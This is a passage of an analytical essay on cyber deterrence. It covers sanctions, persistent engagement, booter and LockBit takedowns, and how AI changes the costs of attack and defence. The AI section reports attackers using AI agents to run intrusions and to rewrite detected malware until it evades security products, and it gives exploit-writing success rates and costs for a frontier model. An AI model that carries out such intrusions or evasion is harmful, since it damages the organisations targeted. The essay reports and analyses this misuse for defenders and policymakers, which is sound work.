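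Some of the hacking may also have moved or become better hidden. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye followed one group that apparently stopped attacking American organisations and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in about the first nine months after the agreement.

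FireEye's figures cover only its customers and the cases it investigated, and one critic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show a trend. The monthly figures also count every intrusion in progress, so they would fall if companies evicted intruders sooner, even if break-ins stayed as common. Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, reported that median dwell time fell by more than a quarter between 2014 and 2015. Faster eviction might therefore explain part of the decline in the monthly figures, but not all of it, because they fell by more than 90 percent.

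Most likely, American pressure and Chinese reforms both contributed, and the agreement mostly confirmed a change already under way. If so, punishment had some effect at a time when the Chinese government had its own reasons to change course.

### What became of the agreement

China made similar promises to Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany, and in November 2015 the G20 accepted the same rule. By 2018 observers disagreed about whether China was keeping its word. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found that China had clearly or probably broken its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. The US Trade Representative also accused China of violating the 2015 agreement, in a report that helped justify tariffs, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15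 agreement on espionage*.

Others thought the agreement was surviving. CNAS (2018), an American research organisation, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that clearly broke its terms. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said "most people think it's holding", but Inside Cybersecurity's *CSIS' Lewis* adds that the trade war between the two countries might end it.

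These judgments can differ so much because the agreement bans theft for commercial advantage but permits theft for national security. FireEye described a group that broke into an American software company in 2012 and returned in 2014 and 2016 for files on navigation. Such files could help an army or a manufacturer, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing who receives them. A state can therefore steal technology that has both military and commercial uses and say that it kept its promise.

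### Later sanctions and indictments

Governments have punished hackers much more often since 2015. Siebens and Pytlak report that the United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations, and that Australia, Britain and the European Union have extensive legal powers to do the same. Public accusations have also multiplied, and now come from countries such as Singapore, China and Iran as well as the West.

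Siebens and Pytlak found that countries accused of hacking in the past do not seem to have meaningfully reduced it. They call for more research on whether sanctions work and against which kinds of attacker. Nobody has yet measured the effect of a later round of penalties as closely as FireEye measured the decline after 2014, so hacking might have grown even faster without them.

These penalties usually fall on individuals, while the state decides whether to attack. Suppose an indictment stops 20 hackers from travelling abroad, and the state compensates each of them with an extra $50,000 a year. That costs it $1 million a year, far less than the $80 million profit it expects from one attack. Penalties may also come years after the attack. Germany charged a suspected Russian military intelligence officer in May 2020 with hacking its parliament in 2015.

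A warning during an operation is faster but can still arrive too late. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September 2016 about interference in the American election, and his administration sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals by then.

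### Whether better defences can deter states

Siebens and Pytlak think governments have already relied too much on denial, which is the alternative when punishment disappoints. An army whose attack fails loses soldiers and equipment, which weakens its next attack, whereas a hacker who fails loses at most some code or an exploit and learns something about the defence. Failure therefore gives the attacker little reason to stop unless defences make each further attack much harder or more expensive.

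They describe that further cost as apparently negligible, which is too strong. Replacing an IP address costs almost nothing, but brokers seem to pay millions of dollars for the best phone exploits, and an attacker who loses one has to find or buy another. Their argument holds best for attackers who use cheap methods and for states that can afford expensive ones. Nye similarly concludes that good defences stop many criminals, but that a major intelligence service will get through most of them with enough time and effort.

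Siebens and Pytlak therefore want governments to add accountability. They recommend that governments say which acts they will punish, agree on standards of evidence, name the law that an attacker has broken and impose penalties together. This would raise q, and joint sanctions would raise F as well. But they also describe governments as unwilling to accept the drawbacks of penalties large enough to matter. Supporters of punishment can always say that past punishments failed because they were too small or too rare, and this claim is hard to test while punishments stay small and rare.

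Some doubt that either form of deterrence suits cyberspace. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states constantly compete there below the level of armed conflict, so a strategy that succeeds only when adversaries do not act is the wrong one. They prefer persistent engagement, in which defenders contest their adversaries all the time.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. If a state would have launched 100 attacks and launches 80, a sceptic can point to 80 failures of deterrence, while somebody who thinks of deterrence as crime prevention would be satisfied with the 20 that never happened. But nobody can observe those 20. The lack of any catastrophic cyberattack is equally hard to interpret. States may fear retaliation, as Blagden believes, or they may have had no reason to launch one or doubted that it would work.

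Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who served on the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, agree with the sceptics that threats of punishment are poorly suited to cyberspace, but they think denial can deter if it means more than better defences. In conventional war, a defender can discourage an invasion by showing that it can defeat the invading force. The equivalent in cyberspace is to target the attacker's capabilities, for example by seizing the servers it uses or publishing its malware so that others can block it.

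Such operations change the attack condition before the attacker reaches the target. If they destroyed $15 million worth of the state's servers and tools and halved its chance of success, its expected profit would fall from $80 million to $15 million. Destroying another $15 million worth would eliminate the remaining profit. To deter the state, however, the defender would have to convince it that it would suffer such losses again whenever it rebuilt.

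## Disrupting attackers in their own networks

A state that loses its servers and tools once can rebuild them, so since 2018 the United States has tried to inflict such losses repeatedly. Under its doctrine of persistent engagement, American military hackers contest adversaries in cyberspace continuously instead of waiting to respond to an attack. They often "defend forward", acting against hostile operations at or near their source, outside American networks.

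### American strategy since 2018

The doctrine's founding text is *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, a 12-page vision that US Cyber Command released in March 2018. It describes adversaries who weaken American institutions while staying below the level of armed conflict. Cyber Command expected constant pressure near the source of attacks to hinder these adversaries and raise their costs, so that they would move resources from attack to defence. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the command had consulted Richard Harknett, one of the scholars who reject deterrence as a strategy for cyberspace.

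The Defense Department adopted the idea in its cyber strategy of September 2018, which committed American forces to stopping malicious activity at its source even when it fell short of armed conflict. In its previous strategy, from 2015, the department had promised restraint and reserved military responses for the most serious attacks. The 2023 strategy kept the policy of defending forward and drew on five years of operations and on the war in Ukraine. By then the department had concluded that cyber capabilities deter very little if held in reserve or used alone. It planned to combine them with other instruments of power and to put more emphasis on helping allies secure their own networks.

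The national strategy in force in late 2026 is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). It promises to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks, wear down their capabilities and use "all instruments of national power to raise the costs for their aggression". It also promises incentives for private companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks".

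Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from a British defence institute, calls prioritising pre-emptive disruption a major departure, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. The second view is closer on military operations, since stopping attacks at their source has been policy since 2018. The larger change is the role of private companies, which RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, also highlights. The strategy does not specify what companies may do, and American law generally forbids them to break into other people's computers.

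Cyber Command may not have enough people for a more active policy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the command has struggled to field enough forces for its existing missions and went almost a year without a Senate-confirmed leader. The council doubts that the command can support a war and speed up separate disruption campaigns at the same time.

### Why waiting might lose

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Harknett set out the reasoning behind the doctrine in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. They argue that networks connect everyone to everyone else, so states are in "constant contact" whether they want it or not. Software and networks also change all the time, which creates new openings. A state therefore cannot secure its position once and then defend it, as it might a border, but has to keep finding openings before its rivals do.

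Rivals can also gain a great deal without provoking a war. Suppose a state carries out 50 thefts a year, each worth $20 million, against a country that retaliates only for thefts worth more than $100 million. The victim loses $1 billion a year and never responds. Fischerkeller and his co-authors conclude that a government that waits until an attack is serious enough to punish leaves the initiative to its rivals. In *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a 2019 study for Sandia National Laboratories, Uribe, Apolis and colleagues explain that the theory relies on operations instead of threats and seeks contact with adversaries.

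Lonergan and Montgomery (2022), in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, reply that near-constant offensive action cannot deal with the whole range of attackers, and that deterrence is possible under some conditions. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), Nye argues that states need not choose between persistent engagement and deterrence, because persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs.

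The theory gives good reason to respond to many small losses. It does not show that operations abroad are better than stronger defences at home, because that depends on how much each operation disrupts the attacker and how quickly the attacker recovers.

### How an operation imposes costs

Disruption can deprive attackers of tools, infrastructure, time and trust. In November 2018 Cyber Command began posting samples of foreign malware on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, so that defenders could block them. Seizing servers and domain names cuts attackers off from the machines they have infected and takes their staff away from attacks while they rebuild. Publishing the names of a group's members, or running a fake criminal service, makes criminals wonder who else is working with the police.

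Suppose a criminal group carries out 40 attacks a year and expects a profit of $50,000 from each, as in the first example of the attack condition, for a total of $2 million. An operation against the group destroys $500,000 worth of servers and tools and stops its work for six weeks, costing it about $230,000 more in lost profit. Three such operations a year would wipe out the whole $2 million. The same three operations against a state that expects $80 million from a single attack would destroy $1.5 million worth of equipment and stop its work for 18 weeks. The delay might hurt the state more than the expense, but only if the secret it wants loses value quickly.

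Disruption can also deprive the disrupting side of intelligence. To wreck an attacker's server, a government often has to use the access it was using to spy on the attacker, and it usually loses that access once the attacker notices.

### Three kinds of military operation

The best-known early operation was against the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that used fake social media accounts to influence American politics. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut the company's internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections and kept it offline for about a day afterwards, while officials counted votes. According to The Strategist, American officials said that such operations had stopped Russian disruption of the election, but they published no measurements to support this. A day or two offline could prevent a burst of false reports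 about the count, but not the posts made in the months before the election. Facebook was still removing accounts linked to the company in 2020.

The effects of the action against TrickBot are easier to count. TrickBot was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, whose operators sold access to ransomware gangs. American officials feared that someone would use it to disrupt the 2020 election. In September 2020, infected computers received a false update that cut them off from their controllers, and *The Washington Post* later reported that Cyber Command was responsible. Microsoft separately obtained a court order against TrickBot's servers. Microsoft had identified 69, and the operators tried to add 59 more. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128, or 94 percent.

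TrickBot recovered within months. The security company Check Point ranked it the most widespread malware in the world in February 2021. Police had taken down the previous leader, Emotet, a botnet that had often spread TrickBot, the month before. The disruption of TrickBot did cover the election period, which may have been its main purpose. The share of servers disabled was a poor guide to how long the damage would last, because the operators could rent new ones.

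In "hunt forward" missions, Cyber Command sends a team to search a partner country's networks for intruders, at that country's invitation. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. General Timothy Haugh, then head of the command, told Congress in 2024 that its teams had deployed 22 times to 17 countries in the previous year, and that the missions had led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples. These figures measure the command's activity. How much the missions set attackers back depends on how many of the samples were still in use and how hard they were to replace, and the command has not published either.

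### Police takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Researchers have measured police operations much more carefully, especially those against "booters", websites that let customers knock somebody offline with a flood of traffic, often for a few dollars a month. Honeypots around the world record such attacks, so researchers can compare the weekly count after a takedown with the count expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

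In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied the largest campaign, which began in December 2022. Four of the same researchers had earlier measured the effects of actions taken between 2016 and 2018. The last column of the table shows how many weeks' worth of attacks each drop prevented, calculated by multiplying the drop's size by its length.

| Action | Drop in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
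|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| The FBI seizes 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

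The forum's decision to close its booter section prevented the most attacks, probably because it made every booter harder to find. The 2022 figure is an upper limit, since attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues describe the 2018 and 2022 recoveries as taking about equally long, so the difference between ten weeks and six may come from the two studies' methods.

Booters recovered quickly because the police had seized their domain names, which were easy to replace. Of the 48 services seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) similarly reports that the 2018 seizures removed the booters' websites but probably did not take down the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify their attacks. One seized service had a replacement domain ready and was among the world's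 million most popular websites three days later.

Seized booters could return easily but struggled to regain customers. Of the 48 services, 23 never came back, and the revived sites got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the originals. If the number of attacks recovered anyway, customers must have gone elsewhere. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new ones appeared. The seizures seriously hurt the booters they hit but disrupted the market only briefly.

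The second wave matters more for persistent engagement, which depends on repetition. If each operation reduces attacks for six weeks, police would need eight or nine operations a year to keep attacks down. But the second wave came less than five months after the first, and all 11 booters it hit returned, half of them within 42 hours. After buying a new domain, they typically needed two hours to get back online, compared with eight in the first wave. The remaining operators were presumably the most committed and had learned what to expect. The assumption in the criminal group example, that the group's third loss would hurt as much as its first, may therefore be too optimistic.

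Vu and colleagues did see signs of a cumulative effect on attitudes. Forum users were more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, and fewer believed that booters were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post about the same study, suggests aiming for a market that never feels stable, so that booters stop being casual tools for teenagers. In April 2026 police seized 53 more domains and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to headlines listed by the security company Aviatrix.

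Discouraging customers may be cheaper than closing booter services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people searching for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

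### What happened to LockBit

LockBit was a ransomware business that rented its software to "affiliates", who broke into companies and gave LockBit 20 percent of any ransom. Computer Weekly reports that LockBit accounted for 25 percent of the victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in 2023. In February 2024 police from several countries seized 34 of its servers and 1,000 decryption keys, arrested two affiliates and took over its website to publish what they had found. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States offered $10 million for his capture.

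LockBit had a new website running within a week and looked almost as busy as before. It claimed 526 victims in 2024, more than any other group, according to American Banker's *Bank ransomware threat LockBit appears to be on the decline* (2025). But its income fell by almost 80 percent, a figure that *Inside LockBit* (2025) takes from the research company Chainalysis. Many of the claims seem to have been false. Trend Micro, which had helped the police, saw few successful attacks after the operation, according to its *Trend and customers reap benefits of strategic intelligence-first approach* (2024). Two criminal forums also banned LockBit's leader.

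In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit and published the database its affiliates used. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, uses the records, which cover just over four months, to study how the business had changed. Only 18 victims paid in that time, for a total of about $2.5 million. One of them paid $2.1 million, so the other 17 paid an average of roughly $20,000. LockBit had also begun to accept anyone who paid a $777 fee as an affiliate, probably because its better affiliates had left.

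Gray and colleagues report that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54 percent before the operation to 11.5 percent after it. These figures are probably not comparable, because the first seems to count affiliates who were ever paid and the second counts victims who paid. A fairer comparison is the share of affiliates who received any ransom, which fell from 80 of 194 (41 percent) to 10 of 75 (13 percent). Even this comparison exaggerates the decline, because the earlier affiliates had about two years to collect a ransom and the later ones had four months. The large fall in income is better evidence.

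This damage lasted over a year, compared with a few weeks for the booter seizures. LockBit's main asset was its reputation, which it could not replace as easily as a domain name. Affiliates have to trust the operator to keep their names secret, and victims have to believe that paying will get their files back. The police attacked that trust by displaying affiliates' user names and showing that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete.

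Some affiliates moved to other gangs. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* reports that breaches by a rival group, Play, rose from five in January 2024 to 43 in March, then fell to 25 in April. The newcomer RansomHub's victims rose from four in February to 16 in April. However, according to Gray and colleagues, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues found limited displacement when they evaluated five types of police action using the names of victims that gangs published. The consultancy S-RM (2025) thinks takedowns help mainly in the short term, because new groups form and grow until the police act against them too.

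### Escalation, allies and the measure of success

Most of these criminals could not retaliate on the scale of a state. Jason Healey of Columbia University argued in 2019 that persistent engagement is a gamble on how adversaries will react. They may back down or hit back harder, especially if they believe that the United States started the fight. A 2018 commentary in The Cipher Brief objected that Cyber Command's vision did not recognise the risk that such an active defence might not work and make miscalculation more likely. Uribe and colleagues add that one side may intend an intrusion as defensive reconnaissance while the other sees it as preparation for an attack.

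Fischerkeller expects rivals to learn through repeated contact what each will tolerate, a process he calls tacit bargaining. The known American operations have not led to any publicly known cyberattack large enough to count as war, which supports him, although governments may have kept some reprisals secret. Smaller reprisals do happen. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser in 2018, denial-of-service attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks while attacks in most other countries fell. Nye recommends that governments tell adversaries explicitly what they are doing and why, rather than rely on tacit bargaining alone.

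Attackers often rent servers in friendly countries, so defending forward can mean operating inside an ally's networks. This problem came up in 2016, when Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's propaganda on servers in several countries and American officials argued over whether to warn their governments. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, pointed out that an operation can also destroy access that an ally's spies were using, and that adversaries might deliberately work through allied countries to cause disputes. He proposed that NATO members agree in advance on when one may act in another's networks. Hunt forward missions avoid the problem because the host country invites the team, but they cannot reach servers in Russia or China.

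There is also no agreed way to tell whether the doctrine is working. Supporters can credit persistent engagement if attacks fall and say the country needs more of it if they rise. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging each operation by its severity, its scope, how long its effects last and what it signals to others. They also separate the effect on one group from the effect on crime as a whole, which matters for LockBit because its income collapsed while its rivals grew.

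These standards are hard to apply to military operations because outsiders can't count a foreign intelligence service's intrusions the way they can use honeypots to count floods of traffic. Cyber Command could still test itself privately by writing down, before each operation, how many weeks it expects the target's recovery to take, and later comparing that estimate with what it observes.

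## How AI changes the cost of attack and defence

Seizing an attacker's tools does lasting damage only if they take a long time to replace. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, described a Russian espionage group that had handed the work of replacing its tools to AI agents. According to the company's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the agents checked whether security products caught the group's malware and rewrote any that was caught until it passed undetected.

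Most ways of raising the cost of cyberattack work by using up attackers' skilled labour. Attackers need people to find flaws, write exploits, study each victim's network and replace whatever defenders discover, and few people can do this well. AI systems now do much of this work for both attackers and defenders.

### The attack condition when labour is cheap

AI most directly affects C in the attack condition, pG > C + qF. The table shows the criminal and the state from the first example, assuming AI cuts their costs to a tenth.

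| | Criminal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (pG) | $150,000 | $100 million |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $50,000 | $0 |
| Cost (C) without AI | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected profit without AI | $50,000 | $80 million |
| Cost (C) with AI | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Expected profit with AI | $95,000 | $98 million |
| Expected profit with AI if C then doubles | $90,000 | $96 million |

The criminal's profit nearly doubles, while the state's rises by less than a quarter, because cost was never much of an obstacle for the state. Doubling C used to eliminate the criminal's profit but now reduces it by only $5,000. The smallest prize worth the criminal's effort falls from about $333,000 to about $183,000, so smaller companies become targets. Researched messages lost money at $50 each, but at $5 each, 1,000 of them would cost $5,000 and bring in $25,000.

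Cheaper attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The criminal with $30,000, who could not afford one attack before, can now afford six. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. Running attempts in parallel also removes much of the opportunity cost, because an attacker with enough AI agents can attack two companies that a small team would have to choose between. Being a little harder to rob than its neighbour therefore protects a company less than it used to.

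Anthropic thinks the potential gains, G, have stayed largely the same. But they may grow for thefts of bulk data, which used to be worth little to anyone without the staff to read it. The Russian group, for example, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files.

AI could raise or lower q, the chance of punishment. Attribution is harder because skilled work no longer suggests that a state was responsible, and because attackers can run their agents on stolen AI accounts, so that the activity traces to the accounts' owners. But when attackers use a company's model, the company may see them preparing the attack. Capable attackers can avoid this by running open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers such models already powerful enough for many kinds of misuse.

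### Attackers caught using AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, which had broken into government and critical infrastructure networks in several countries. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to freely available security-testing software and let it carry out many stages of the intrusions, including deciding what to try next and what data to collect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the highest possible risk score. The group used only 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but unlike theirs, its software linked the techniques together with little human help.

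Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Of these accounts, 67.3 percent had used Claude to write malware, but only 6.5 percent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score.

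The risk score is Anthropic's own and includes potential harm, so the rise does not mean successful attacks became more common. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, which may not be typical. The weak association with skill is still consistent with the attack condition, in which easily available expertise matters most to people who had little of their own.

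By September 2026 Anthropic had found the autonomous methods of the 2025 campaign among criminals and activists as well as spies.

| Attacker | What the attacker did with AI |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and rebuilt detected malware automatically |
| One French-speaking activist | Pursued 42 targets and got inside at least 14 |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
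| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |

These are the most notable cases from one company, which sees only how people use its own models. Nobody knows how much the attackers would have achieved without AI. They used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. But the attackers did not have Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases probably understate what AI makes possible.

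The automatic rebuilding of malware matters most for cost imposition because it makes sharing discoveries less effective. If AI can replace a $200,000 tool for $2,000, defenders have to expose the tool 100 times to cost the attacker as much as one exposure did before. In Bianco's pyramid, tools move down towards file hashes and IP addresses, which attackers can replace easily. Anthropic says only that attackers can "at least in theory" get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The agents also need a copy of the security product to practise against, and they do not have a copy of a company's own detection rules.

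### What it costs to find a flaw

The best published cost figures come from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the model a program's code and asked each copy to start from a different file and find a vulnerability.

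| Task | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash machines, and several dozen other findings |
| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which processes video | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw and several others |
| One exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | Full control of a machine from an ordinary account, after half a day |

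The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. If all the runs produced 40 findings, each finding cost up to $500. However, a flaw is not necessarily usable in an attack, and Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The figures also leave out the wages of the people who set up the tests and checked the results. For both reasons, they are not comparable with the millions that brokers offer for a reliable phone exploit.

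Turning a flaw into an exploit has also become much easier. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Mythos Preview picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

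### Project Glasswing

The same searches help defenders if somebody fixes the flaws. Anthropic therefore launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries later joined the project.

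Companies that scan their own code can fix flaws quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model that anyone could buy. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers, have patched flaws much more slowly. Anthropic scans these projects itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

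| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

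Critics think even these figures overstate the project's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That broader count, shown on the dashboard, rose by 208 in the same two months, from 421 to 629. It is the better guide to how many flaws have been fixed, but outsiders cannot check all of it while Anthropic keeps the details secret. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to having to trust the company.

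The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not describing vulnerabilities. Handling these false alarms took time that could have gone into fixing flaws.

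### Why fixes arrive late

Finding flaws is easy to speed up, because a thousand copies of a model can read a thousand files at once. Fixing them depends on a series of people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, someone who knows the program has to change it without breaking anything else, and then every user has to install the new version. External firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings by November, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked for slower reporting.

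In October 2026 Anthropic began offering scans to open-source projects on request. Many projects have chosen to receive reports that no human has checked, which leaves the checking to their maintainers. KIberblick's own much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80 percent now have fixes. KIberblick has an interest in this comparison, and 15 projects is a small sample, but the result suggests that reporting carefully achieves more than reporting in large numbers.

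A released fix protects only the people who install it. According to figures from the security company Edgescan, collected in *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to deal with serious flaws in web applications, a range that has stayed flat for years. Installing an update may mean testing it against other software and restarting machines that a hospital or factory needs, and cheaper bug-finding does not shorten that work.

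Once a fix is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw. The researchers in RAND's study of zero-days took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, while AI wrote the Linux exploit in half a day. The table shows how many days attackers would have an exploit before a company installs the fix, if the attackers start work when the fix is released.

| Company installs the fix after | Exploit takes 22 days | Exploit takes half a day |
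|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 38 days | 59.5 days |
| 30 days | 8 days | 29.5 days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 6.5 days |

A company that installed fixes within a week used to be ahead of an attacker who needed three weeks to exploit the flaw. It is now exposed for most of that week, but is still far better off than a company that takes two months.

Many attackers exploit flaws before a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 the first attack came an average of 63 days after the fix. In 2024 it came an average of one day before the fix, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before. AI cannot explain most of this change, because the average had already fallen to five days after the fix by 2023. These averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

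### How long attackers will have the advantage

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders "eventually", though they say attackers may benefit more in the short term. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now use them routinely to find flaws first. Developers can scan new code before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the release.

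Rescorla agrees that attackers currently have the advantage and thinks they may keep it for some time. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell AI tools that a worried company would buy, but the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a similar warning in June, according to DW.

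Restricting the best models was meant to give defenders a head start. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm AISLE used small open models to detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. AISLE showed the models the relevant pieces of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. Still, an attacker could split a program into pieces and have a small model check each one. Some developers therefore wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, so that all defenders could use it. That would also have given it to attackers, and the slow progress of fixes suggests that most defenders could not have kept up.

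VulnCheck doubts that the danger is so great. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the count covers flaws that a defender found and reported and omits those that attackers find for themselves. If maintainers fixed the reported flaws before attackers noticed them, the low number reflects Glasswing's success.

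AI-assisted defence could also make an attacker's stock of zero-days less valuable. If defenders' scans cut the life of a $5 million exploit from the 6.9-year average RAND found to one year, the access it gives would cost $5 million a year instead of about $725,000. Different people seem to be finding the same flaws more often. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

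How long attackers keep the advantage probably depends on the software. A browser has a paid team behind it and updates itself, so its makers can plausibly find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. An old router or hospital device may never receive another update, in which case attackers will keep the advantage until somebody replaces it. Scanning the same programs every few months with the best available model would help test whether defenders are winning. If they are, the number of new serious flaws found should fall even as the models improve.

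### Which costs survive

Measures that only make an attack tedious lose the most value. An intruder used to need days to study an unusual network layout or unpublished code, but Mythos Preview can reconstruct a program's likely source code from the compiled version and search it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on friction to become considerably weaker and those that impose "hard barriers" to remain important. Tarpits also lose value, while decoys remain useful mainly as alarms.

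Their tests on Linux support the distinction. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no successful remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. However, one of their examples of a hard barrier, hiding the memory location of the operating system's core, did not stop attacks from an ordinary account on the machine, because the model found a second flaw that revealed the location. This kind of barrier forces the attacker to find another flaw, which AI also makes easier.

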